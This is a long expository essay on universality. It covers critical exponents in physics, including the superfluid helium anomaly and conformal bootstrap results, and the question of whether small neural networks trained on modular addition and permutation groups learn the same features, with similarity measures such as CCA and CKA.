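Landau's theory gives the right exponents above four dimensions. Dyson's model shows the effect of interaction range. Changing its parameter c, which controls how strongly distant spins affect each other, can replace one fixed point with another.

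Most other details of a material are irrelevant in the technical sense, including the type of lattice and weak forces between more distant neighbours. These details still affect the critical temperature. The exact critical K for the Ising model is 0.441 on a square lattice and 0.275 on a triangular one, although ν is 1 for both. The details also affect the amplitudes, the constants in front of the power laws, because a change of one degree shifts different materials by different amounts along the relevant direction.

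Marginal details neither grow nor fade under renormalization. Ebel and colleagues discuss a square lattice whose horizontal and vertical couplings differ. At the critical point, this difference survives at every scale and stretches the pattern of correlations from circles into ellipses. The model has a family of fixed points, all with the same exponents. In some other models, a marginal coupling does change the exponents. The two-dimensional Ashkin–Teller model, which couples two Ising models, has exponents that vary continuously along a line of critical points.

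### Tuning and corrections to scaling

A system shows its critical exponents only when every relevant parameter is tuned to its critical value. The magnets in the table above started less than 2% from K*, on opposite sides, and after eight steps they no longer resembled each other. One was approaching the fixed point where all spins are independent, and the other was approaching the fixed point where all spins are aligned. Magnets above the critical temperature also resemble each other at large scales, but only because blocks of nearly independent spins obey the central limit theorem.

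An experimenter can usually bring a magnet to its critical point by adjusting only the temperature, because with no external field the symmetry between up and down keeps the other relevant parameter at zero. Real fluids have no exact symmetry of this kind, so the experimenter has to adjust both temperature and pressure.

Tuning cannot be perfect, so the relevant deviation grows while the irrelevant ones fade. In the three-dimensional Ising class, each doubling of the length scale multiplies the temperature deviation by about 3 and the slowest-fading irrelevant deviation by about 0.56. If a magnet is 0.1% away from its critical temperature, its temperature deviation grows a thousandfold in a little over six doublings, while the irrelevant deviation shrinks to about 3% of its original size. In two dimensions, the factor for the irrelevant deviation is exactly 1/4, and Meurice's three-parameter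 calculation gave 0.20.

What remains of the irrelevant deviations appears in measurements as a correction to the power law. With t for the fractional distance below the critical temperature, the magnetization near the transition is

M ≈ B t^β (1 + a t^θ)

B and a vary from material to material, but θ is the same throughout a class, about 0.52 for the three-dimensional Ising class. Suppose the correction term a t^θ is 0.1 when the magnet is 1% below its critical temperature. It is then 0.03 at 0.1% below and 0.009 at 0.01% below. Ignoring the correction and reading β from the local slope of the data on logarithmic axes would give 0.374, 0.342 and 0.331 at these three distances, although the true value is 0.326.

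## How well universality classes are confirmed

Measurements on fluids and magnets agree with the calculated exponents of the three-dimensional Ising class to within about 5%. The best calculations agree with each other far more closely, to within 0.00002. The most precise comparison of theory with experiment comes from superfluid helium, which belongs to a different class. The measured and calculated values of its exponent ν differ by 0.0008, and this difference has gone unexplained for about twenty years.

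### The three-dimensional Ising class

| Evidence | β | ν | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, U₃P₄ | 0.315 ± 0.015 | | |
| Fluid, first result | 0.324 ± 0.002 | | |
| Fluid, second result | 0.341 ± 0.002 | | |
| Field theory, 1998 | 0.326 ± 0.001 | 0.6304 ± 0.0013 | 0.0335 ± 0.0025 |
| Monte Carlo simulation, 2021 | 0.32642 ± 0.00003 | 0.62998 ± 0.00005 | 0.03628 ± 0.00004 |
| Conformal bootstrap, 2024 | 0.3264187 ± 0.0000001 | 0.6299710 ± 0.0000001 | 0.03629761 ± 0.00000005 |

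The exponent η describes the critical point, where the correlation between two spins a distance r apart falls as 1/r^(1+η). The field-theory values come from a renormalization group calculation listed in *Solving the 3d Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap II* (2014), and the last two rows come from Chang and colleagues. In all three calculated rows, β is derived from the formula β = ν(1 + η)/2. The class also includes binary mixtures, which are pairs of liquids that separate below a critical temperature. Their order parameter is the difference in composition between the two layers.

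The laboratory values don't confirm the third decimal place of β. The second fluid result differs from the calculated value by seven times its stated error. Fluids are difficult to measure because near the critical point they become so compressible that they sag under their own weight. Lipa, Nissen and colleagues note in *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity* that in a xenon sample one millimetre high, the density gradient substantially distorts the data within about 0.01% of the critical temperature. Experimenters therefore have to rely on data from further away, where corrections to the power law shift the apparent exponent. Lipa and colleagues consider such tests "only weak support for the theory".

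The high-precision values in the table are for an idealised model and do not compare materials. They give the exponent that a member of the class should have, but only measurements on a particular fluid or magnet can show whether it belongs to the class.

### Simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation generates random arrangements of spins with the probabilities that the model assigns them. Physicists simulate cubes with L spins along each edge, near the critical temperature, and measure how certain quantities change with L. For example, the sensitivity of some ratios to temperature grows in proportion to L^(1/ν), so measuring this growth gives ν.

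Small cubes of spins give slightly wrong exponents because details that stop mattering in large cubes still affect the result. In the XY class, which includes superfluid helium, the largest error, called the leading correction, shrinks as L^(−0.79), where L is the number of spins along each edge. At L = 200, it is still 1.5% of its value at L = 1. Hasenbusch (2025), in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling*, removed most of the error by adding a second interaction between more distant neighbours, which kept the model in the same class, and adjusting its strength until the leading correction vanished.

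He also warns that a good fit doesn't guarantee that the error bar is large enough. At a slightly different strength of the second force, a standard fit gave η = 0.03863 ± 0.00005 and passed the usual statistical test of its quality. That value was wrong by about nine times the stated error because the fit left out a correction.

### The conformal bootstrap

The conformal bootstrap calculates exponents without a lattice, forces or any other microscopic model. It starts from the scaling dimension Δ of each fluctuating quantity. At the critical point, the correlation between a quantity's values at two points falls as 1/r^(2Δ). The local magnetization, σ, and the local energy, ε, determine the main exponents in three dimensions:

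η = 2Δ_σ − 1 and ν = 1/(3 − Δ_ε)

The method assumes that the critical point looks the same after any transformation that preserves angles, even if the change of scale varies from place to place. This is called conformal symmetry. It allows physicists to calculate the correlation among four points in two ways, either by first combining points 1 and 2 and points 3 and 4, or by first combining 2 and 3 and 1 and 4. Both must give the same answer. In the simplest case, subtracting one from the other gives an equation of the form

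p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + p₃F₃ + … = 0

Each F is a known function of the scaling dimensions and the positions of the points. Each p is unknown but cannot be negative, because it is the square of a real coefficient. A computer tries a pair of values for Δ_σ and Δ_ε and searches for a combination of the equation at different positions that makes every term positive. If it finds one, the terms cannot add to zero, so no consistent theory has those dimensions.

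The only other inputs are general properties of the class, such as the number of dimensions, the symmetry between up and down, and the number of relevant quantities. In *Solving the 3D Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap* (2012), the known Ising exponents lay at a corner of the region this test allowed. The 2014 sequel added an unproved conjecture to pick out a single point, and obtained values two to three times more precise than the best simulations of the time. Later calculations combined the equations for several quantities and isolated a small island of allowed values without using that conjecture. Chang and colleagues then included the stress tensor, which describes the flow of energy and momentum, and shrank the island's area by a factor of 40 to 50.

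The bootstrap's error bars are rigorous bounds, given its assumptions. One of these is that the three-dimensional Ising model has conformal symmetry, which nobody has proved. A simulation that does not assume this symmetry gives a value of ν within 0.000009 of the bootstrap's, and this agreement is important evidence. *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions* (Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) extended the bootstrap to fractional dimensions between three and four and found very good overall agreement with other methods, although no material can test those predictions.

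### The superfluid helium discrepancy

Liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, when it cools below about 2.17 kelvin. Its order parameter has a size and a phase angle, like an arrow in a plane, so theory puts it in the three-dimensional XY class. Physicists call this the lambda transition because the graph of the specific heat, the heat needed to warm the liquid by one degree, resembles the Greek letter λ. Close to the transition, the specific heat follows

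C ≈ (A/α)|t|^(−α) + B

where t is the fractional distance from the transition temperature. Theory relates α to ν through α = 2 − 3ν.

The exponent α is very close to zero, which makes it hard to measure. As t goes from 0.01 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the factor |t|^(−α) falls by 19% if α is −0.0127 and by 23% if α is −0.0152. Distinguishing these two curves while also fitting A and B requires accurate data over many powers of ten in t.

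Helium is unusually well suited to testing universality. Its superfluid transition occurs along a line of temperatures and pressures instead of at a single point, and the temperature is almost uniform within the superfluid. Gravity still blurs the transition on Earth, since pressure rises with depth and changes the transition temperature by 1.3 millionths of a degree per centimetre. Keeping the blur below a billionth of a degree would require a sample about a hundredth of a millimetre thick, but the correlation length would then be large enough for the walls to affect the whole sample.

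Lipa and colleagues therefore sent their experiment into orbit on the space shuttle *Columbia* in 1992. They used small pulses of energy to heat liquid helium in a copper sphere and measured each rise in temperature to better than a billionth of a degree. The data came within two billionths of a degree of the transition and showed no sign of blurring. After correcting for cosmic rays, residual gas and other disturbances, they published a final value of α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003 in 2003.

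At the time, this looked like a success for the theory. The two recent predictions were −0.0113 ± 0.0010 and −0.0146 ± 0.0008, and the measurement lay between them. The disagreement became clear as the calculations improved:

| Evidence | Year | ν | α = 2 − 3ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium, superfluid density | 1984 | 0.6717 ± 0.0004 | −0.0151 ± 0.0012 |
| Helium, specific heat in orbit | 2003 | 0.6709 ± 0.0001 | −0.0127 ± 0.0003 |
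| Magnet SmMnO₃, specific heat | 2012 | 0.6710 ± 0.0003 | −0.0130 ± 0.0009 |
| Magnet CsMnF₃, specific heat | 2014 | 0.6720 ± 0.0013 | −0.016 ± 0.004 |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 2019 | 0.67169 ± 0.00007 | −0.0151 ± 0.0002 |
| Conformal bootstrap | 2019 | 0.67175 ± 0.00010 | −0.0153 ± 0.0003 |
| Field theory, seven-loop | 2021 | 0.6708 ± 0.0004 | −0.0123 ± 0.0011 |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 2025 | 0.67172 ± 0.00002 | −0.01515 ± 0.00007 |

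Hasenbusch performed both simulations in the table. The bootstrap values are from *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (Chester, Landry and colleagues, 2019). An earlier bootstrap result, ν = 0.6719 ± 0.0012, was compatible with both the simulations and the orbital experiment. The 2019 calculation is precise enough to distinguish between them, and it agrees with the simulations. The orbital value differs from the 2025 simulation by only 0.12% of ν, but this is eight times the experiment's stated error.

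Rychkov (2020), in *Conformal bootstrap and the λ-point specific heat experimental anomaly*, points out that the renormalization group had not settled the matter by itself. Its seven-loop result is closer to the experiment than to the simulations, but it comes from a divergent series, and Hasenbusch notes that the error bars of such calculations depend on the judgement of the people who make them. The simulations and the bootstrap agree with each other and have much smaller errors, so they are the better guide to the exponent of the XY class.

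An earlier analysis of the same orbital flight also suggests that the final error bar may be too small. It gave α = −0.0105 ± 0.0004. The final value differs from this by almost six times the earlier error, and about 90% of the change came from better calibration of the thermometers. However, Lipa and colleagues tried several alternative fits to the final data, and none moved α beyond −0.0133. If the theory is right, the unaccounted error probably comes from something they did not vary.

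Other measurements on helium have not resolved the problem. The fraction of the liquid that is superfluid vanishes with an exponent that should equal ν. The 1984 value in the table agrees with the simulations, but later experiments gave 0.6705 ± 0.0006 and 0.67016 ± 0.00008. The second is far below the simulated value, although its error includes only statistical uncertainty. Lipa and colleagues noticed that both sets of data depart systematically from the curves fitted to them and suggested that the stated errors were too small.

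Accounts differ on whether the anomaly has been resolved. *Bootstrapping frustrated magnets* (2024) credits the bootstrap with contributing to its "resolution". *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) says the disagreement requires further experimental study, and Hasenbusch would like the data reanalysed or new measurements made. Both positions are reasonable, because the bootstrap has largely settled the theoretical value but has not explained the measured one. Lipa and colleagues warned that the extreme cost of their experiment made an independent repeat unlikely for quite some time.

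### Samples between two classes

Real samples can show exponents that belong to no class. For example, some magnets have spins that lie in a plane but slightly prefer one axis in that plane. Far from the transition, the preference hardly matters, and such a magnet behaves like a member of the XY class, with β = 0.349. Very close to the transition, it behaves like an Ising magnet, with β = 0.326. An experiment that covers the range in between can give an intermediate value. Physicists call the change from one set of exponents to another crossover.

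The renormalization group predicts where this happens. At the XY fixed point, each doubling of the length scale multiplies the deviation in temperature by 2.81 and the preference for one axis by 3.40. Suppose the preference starts at 0.001, in units where either quantity becomes important when it reaches 1. If the magnet is 1% from its critical temperature, the temperature deviation reaches 1 first, after between four and five doublings. At 0.01%, the preference reaches 1 first, after between five and six. The crossover is at about 0.3%. An experimenter whose measurements stop 1% from the critical temperature could therefore assign the magnet to the wrong class and still get a good fit.

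Symmetry and dimension are also not always enough to predict the exponents. The four-state clock model, the standard model of spins that can point in only four directions in a plane, has Ising exponents because it is mathematically identical to two Ising models that do not interact. The preference for four directions is slightly irrelevant at the XY fixed point, which would suggest XY exponents, but Hasenbusch explains that the model starts too far from that point for the flow to carry it there. With five directions, simulations do find a continuous transition at which the full symmetry of the circle reappears.

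Physicists sometimes disagree about whether a class exists at all. *Bootstrapping frustrated magnets* addresses a long controversy over magnets in which no arrangement of the spins can satisfy all the competing forces between neighbours. Renormalization group calculations have given conflicting answers, partly because each has to cut off or resum an infinite series.

### Exponents that vary continuously

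In 1971, the year in which Kadanoff and Griffiths formulated the universality hypothesis, Rodney Baxter found an exact solution that seemed to contradict it. His eight-vertex model is equivalent to two Ising models on interlocking square lattices, coupled by a force that involves four spins at a time. Its exponents depend on the strength of this coupling through a parameter μ:

ν = π/(2μ), β = π/(16μ) and γ = 7π/(8μ)

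Here γ describes how strongly the magnet responds to a small external field. Without the coupling, μ = π/2, which gives the usual two-dimensional Ising values ν = 1 and β = 0.125. At μ = 2π/3, ν falls to 0.75 and β to about 0.094. The dimension, the symmetry and the range of the forces are the same in both cases, so they do not determine the exponents here. The coupling is marginal, like the one in the Ashkin–Teller model.

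Masuo Suzuki observed in 1974 that some ratios of these exponents do not depend on μ. β/ν is always 1/8, and γ/ν is always 7/4. He proposed measuring the distance from the transition by the correlation length instead of the temperature. The magnetization is then proportional to the correlation length raised to the power −1/8 throughout the family. Physicists call this weak universality. Interpretability researchers use the same phrase for the unrelated claim that networks learn solutions from a common family, but which ones they learn is partly arbitrary.

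### Proof, derivation and observation

The strongest mathematical results are for two dimensions and for more than four. Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly in 1944, and mathematicians have since proved that its critical behaviour is the same on a broad family of flat lattices. They have also proved that the Ising model with nearest-neighbour forces has Landau's exponents above four dimensions. No one has proved that the exponents in the first table are correct for the three-dimensional model. Physicists derive them by approximate or conditional methods and rely on them because the methods agree. Nor has anyone proved that a real fluid belongs to the class, since that depends on the fluid's actual forces.

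### A standard for other claims

Claims of universality in other fields can be compared with this evidence in several respects. Physicists agree on the number to compare, such as ν, before they measure it in a new system. They publish it with an error bar so that others can tell whether two values conflict, though the helium results suggest that some error bars are too small. They also obtain it by independent methods. The orbital experiment measured heat, Hasenbusch simulated spins on a lattice, and Chester and colleagues did neither, so a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

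The prediction can also fail. *Stability of universal properties against perturbations of the Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a test in which researchers altered the algorithm that simulates an XY magnet. In the XY class, one ratio has a known value at the critical point, and a second ratio follows a known curve when plotted against the first. At one setting of the alteration, the data matched neither. The estimate of ν rose from about 0.7 to 0.9 as the researchers excluded the smaller lattices, and they concluded that the transition was "definitely not" in the XY class.

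## Stating the feature claim, with small networks as the test case

Evidence can refute the claim that "features are universal" only if the claim specifies what may differ between the networks (X), what they should share (Y), and how closely they must agree (Z).

### Three choices

The smallest change between two networks is a new random seed. Researchers can also change the width (the number of neurons in each layer), the architecture, the training data, the objective or the modality (the kind of input, such as images or text). Agreement across a wider range of changes is more surprising, and evidence from a narrow range does not establish it. Li and colleagues varied only the initial weights, so their results cannot show whether a network with a different design would learn the same features.

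There are at least five things that the networks might share:

| What should agree | What this means |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods of inputs | Inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other |
| Subspaces | A group of directions in one network carries the same information as a group in the other |
| Single features | A direction in one network has a counterpart that responds to the same inputs |
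| Circuits | The counterparts also have corresponding connections |
| Algorithms | Both networks reach the answer by the same steps, possibly with different features |

Two networks that agree on one row may differ on the next. They can have matching features but combine them differently, or follow the same steps with different features. Similarity scores for whole layers apply only to the first two rows.

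Before seeing the results, researchers need to decide how similar two features must be to count as a match, because almost any pair will match if the threshold is lenient enough.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way. Weak universality means that networks draw on a common family of solutions, but which ones a given network learns is partly arbitrary. A single similarly trained network without the feature would refute the strong claim. Refuting the weak claim requires a network that solves the task by a method outside the family, which is only possible to identify once the family has been specified. Nobody can specify it for a large language model, but it can be done for small networks trained on some mathematical tasks.

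### Adding numbers by rotation

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number n, and keeping the remainder, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. A network trained on this task receives two numbers, a and b, and produces a logit, or score, for each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest logit.

One way to solve the task is to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, as on a clock face. Let w = 2πk/n, where the whole number k is the frequency. The network stores cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents each input. It then combines them:

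cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the logit

2cos(w(a + b − c)) = 2cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + 2sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, this last step is only a weighted sum, so the output weights can carry it out. The logit is highest when c equals a + b modulo n, because the cosine is then 1. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the logits are:

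| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 1.25 | −0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −2.25 |
| 5 or 6 | −1.80 | 1.25 | −0.55 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, with a lead of 0.75 over the nearest wrong answer. Together they give a lead of 3.2, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Combining frequencies helps more when n is larger. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives a lead of only 0.003.

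Neel Nanda and colleagues discovered this method in networks they had trained to add modulo 113. Other researchers have also found the circles, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity, citing seven earlier studies.

These networks all learn circles, but not all at the same frequencies. When n is prime, no frequency suits the task better than another. For example, multiplying every number by 3 modulo 7 turns each correct sum into another correct sum and each frequency k into 3k. The random initialization therefore has to determine which frequencies a network learns. With n = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, so a network that uses five of them could learn any of about 3.8 million sets. If "the same features" means the same frequencies, strong universality is unlikely to hold here unless the networks learn all of them.

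### From rotations to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone according to certain rules. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five items. Combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, and the order usually matters.

Chughtai and colleagues extended the rotation method to any finite group by replacing angles with matrices. A matrix representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g, so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). (This is a different idea from a network's representation of its inputs.) The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the logit

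tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ changes nothing, which is the case when c = ab. In modular addition the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations. A rotation by θ has trace 2cos θ, which gives the earlier formula.

Every finite group has a fixed list of irreducible matrix representations, which can be combined to build all its others. S₅ has six besides the trivial one, which assigns the number 1 to every element. The "sign" representation is one-dimensional and records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Of the other five, two have four dimensions (called "standard" and "sign-standard"), two have five and one has six.

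The trace of the standard representation is the number of items that c and ab put in the same place, minus one. The correct answer scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2. Adding the sign score, which is +1 or −1, raises the correct answer to 5, while the highest score for a wrong answer stays at 2.

### Fifty networks trained on S₅

Chughtai and colleagues examined in detail one network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Of these, 119 dealt with the standard representation, 7 dealt with the sign representation, and 2 were never active. The traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this two-part approximation reduced the test loss, the error on examples outside the training data, by 70%. Removing the standard product ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to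 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

They then trained the same design with 50 random seeds. The networks most often learned the sign and standard representations, learned sign-standard and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. They also learned them in different orders.

Chughtai and colleagues also trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each architecture. They used a plain network with a hidden layer and a transformer, the design behind language models. They found their algorithm in all of the networks, but the transformers consistently learned fewer representations, despite having more parameters. They concluded that this was compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

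The choice of representation was not completely random. Networks learned the standard representation more often than sign-standard, although both have four dimensions and sign-standard gives better performance for the same total size of weights. With sign-standard, the correct answer leads the best wrong answer by 3, compared with 2 for standard. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn simpler representations more often, but dimension did not reliably predict which ones the networks learned.

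### Cosets or matrices?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S₅ and on S₆, the reorderings of six items, and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the one-dimensional sign representation. They argued that the neurons instead respond to simple facts about where a reordering sends particular items.

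Suppose a neuron has to determine whether two reorderings, one after the other, move item 1 to position 5. The first moves item 1 to some position j, so the answer is yes only if the second moves whatever is in position j to position 5. The neuron can assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. It then takes the value for j and subtracts the value for the position whose item the second reordering moves to position 5. The difference is zero exactly when the answer is yes. Because a ReLU also outputs zero for negative differences, another neuron has to compute the same difference with the signs reversed. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of item and position, and their answers together identify the combined reordering.

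The 24 reorderings that send item 1 to a given position form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. If a neuron works this way, its input from each reordering should depend only on the coset. Across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, grouping inputs by coset reduced the variance for more than 99.2% of neurons, and removed nearly all of it for most of these. Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the size of negative differences instead of setting them to zero. The mean loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account does not predict.

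For the standard representation, the trace counts the items that c and ab put in the same place, and a network that counts shared cosets computes the same score. The two accounts can therefore give the same outputs in every case while describing different computations, so the logits could not have settled the question.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both accounts described real properties of the neurons but that neither explained how the neurons work together. In every network they examined, each neuron used a single matrix representation and was concentrated on cosets. Both properties follow if the neurons project a finite set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A complete circuit has at least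 one neuron for each ordered pair of these vectors, or at least 25 in total.

This also suggests why networks tend to learn the standard representation. The smallest such set for sign-standard has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 of the 128 neurons in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied. The smaller this minimum set is for a representation, the more often the networks learned it.

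Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. They proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they trained on S₅. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. For about half of the networks, their own method gave a guarantee of 0%. Many of these networks deviated from the proposed circuit, and some lacked neurons for certain pairs. A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proven minimum may be well below the network's true accuracy, but the researchers claim to understand only about half of their networks.

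### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition produced a similar dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied their attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs. With ordinary attention, their example network added angles as described above, a method they called the Clock. With attention fixed at constant values, it used another method, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle:

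½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies on a line whose direction depends on a + b, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the disc that contains it. The distance from the centre depends on a − b, and this changes the logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums differ. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the extra factor is only 0.027 for the worst pairs. The network compensates by using several frequencies. It answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

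When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Since the wrong formula did fairly well, a figure like the 84.8% for S₅ is not enough to identify an algorithm without further tests. They also found abrupt switches between the two methods as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, and some networks used neither method.

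Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, replied that the two kinds of network are nearly the same. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's combined inputs traced over every pair of numbers. In both the Clock and the Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the shape was a filled disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of its variance. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of adding or mixing them, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in four dimensions. The disc is a linear projection of this torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

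Their evidence weakens the claim that the two networks have nothing in common, but it does not show that they are identical. Across hundreds of networks, they compared which pairs of numbers activated the neurons most strongly, and found a small but statistically significant difference between constant and ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues had instead measured how much the correct logits vary for reasons other than a − b. On a scale from 0 to 1, their Pizza example scored 0.17 and their Clock example 0.85, so networks can share a disc in the first layer and still differ this much in their outputs.

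### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a description that covers the Clock, the Pizza and plain networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and the two cosets overlap only at 10.

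A neuron whose input follows a cosine does something similar but less exact. It is active for a band of numbers close together on its circle, and McCracken and colleagues call this band an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other bands, and the correct answer gets the most support overall.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n, if the network draws them at random. By their formula, four frequencies modulo 59, or nine modulo 59,000, are enough to give at least an even chance that the correct logit exceeds every other by more than 0.1 per frequency. The networks they trained followed the predicted logarithmic growth, except for plain networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learned all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. They do not know why adding a layer or trainable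 embeddings reduces the number.

### Why the choice varies

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the variation between seeds with a proof about a network with one hidden layer that sees every pair of elements during training. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the irreducible matrix representations. With probability one, training leaves only one of them in each neuron, along with its mirror image if it has one. If the order of combination does not matter, as in addition, the one that remains is almost always the one that was strongest at the start, and each representation is equally likely to remain. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and it uses an approximation that holds while the logits are small.

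The result also shows that whether strong universality holds can depend on a network's width. He and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 neurons to add modulo 15, a task with seven distinct frequencies. Each frequency came to dominate roughly 146 neurons. Another seed would give individual neurons different frequencies, but the network as a whole would almost certainly still contain all seven. A network with only seven neurons would miss any given frequency about a third of the time. When there are few possible features, a wide enough network can therefore satisfy strong universality for the set of features, even though chance decides which one each neuron learns.

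For groups such as S₅, the proof shows that each neuron settles on one representation, but it doesn't show which one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this question as an open problem.

### When agreement is trivial

Whether these networks agree depends on how abstractly one describes their solutions. For S₅, the evidence looks like this:

| Description of the solution | Agreement between networks |
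|---|---|
| It gives the right answers | Complete, because researchers study networks that have learned the task |
| Each neuron uses one matrix representation and concentrates on cosets | All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined |
| The neurons combine in the way that Wu and colleagues propose | Confirmed for about half |
| It uses the same set of matrix representations | Varies with the seed |

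The claim in the top row is trivially true and gives no information about features. The second would be trivial too if it were only that a neuron can be described in terms of matrix representations, because any function on the group, even a table of random numbers, can be written as a weighted sum of their entries. The evidence is that the networks use only a few representations. The sign and standard representations together span 17 of the 120 available dimensions, so a random table would have about 14% of its variance there. In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, they accounted for almost 100% of the variance in the input weights and 94% in the output weights.

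A definition can also be so flexible that it excludes very little. An approximate coset may be a narrow band or almost the whole circle, and any neuron with a cosine-shaped input is active on one. The abstract algorithm's testable claims are that the neurons follow cosines and that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically. On the first, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in many networks without reducing their accuracy. They had expected networks to use exact cosets when n has suitable factors, and introduced approximate ones after finding frequencies that did not fit. Revising a hypothesis this way is legitimate, but the new version needs new tests. They conjecture that it holds for all groups, but have not yet tested those between the extremes of modular addition and permutations.

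The claim that trained networks use only a few matrix representations has content because it rules out some networks that would perform the task perfectly. For example, a network could store all 14,400 products of S₅ in a lookup table and answer correctly every time without favouring any matrix representation. Networks do something close to this during training, when they memorise the examples they have seen long before they can answer new ones.

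The right level of description also depends on what one wants to predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to estimate how many frequencies a new network will need. Predicting which sums the network is most likely to get wrong requires more detail, because a Pizza is weakest when the two numbers are nearly opposite on its circle, while a Clock doesn't have this weakness.

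## Comparing whole representations against chance

For a large image or language model, nobody can list the possible solutions as Chughtai and colleagues could for S₅. Researchers usually begin by asking a coarser question, whether two networks arrange the same inputs in a similar way. They run n inputs through both networks and record the activations at one layer of each in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The columns have no natural pairing, and one table may have more of them than the other, but matching rows describe the same input. If one network takes images and the other takes text, matching rows describe a picture and its caption.

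### Four measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns of X and the weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is usually the average of these correlations. Rotating, stretching or shearing either table doesn't change the score, and this flexibility makes scores too high for wide layers. If both layers have at least n − 1 independent columns, some weighted sum reproduces any pattern across the n inputs, so even two tables of random numbers have perfect correlations. A variant, SVCCA, reduces this problem by first discarding the directions in which the activations vary least.

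Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between inputs. After subtracting each column's mean, its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One gets the same number by calculating the dot product of every pair of rows within X, doing the same within Y, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists. CKA ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, but not uneven stretching. Suppose X has two uncorrelated columns with equal variance, and Y is a copy of X with the second column multiplied by 10. CCA still gives 1, while CKA falls to about 0.71.

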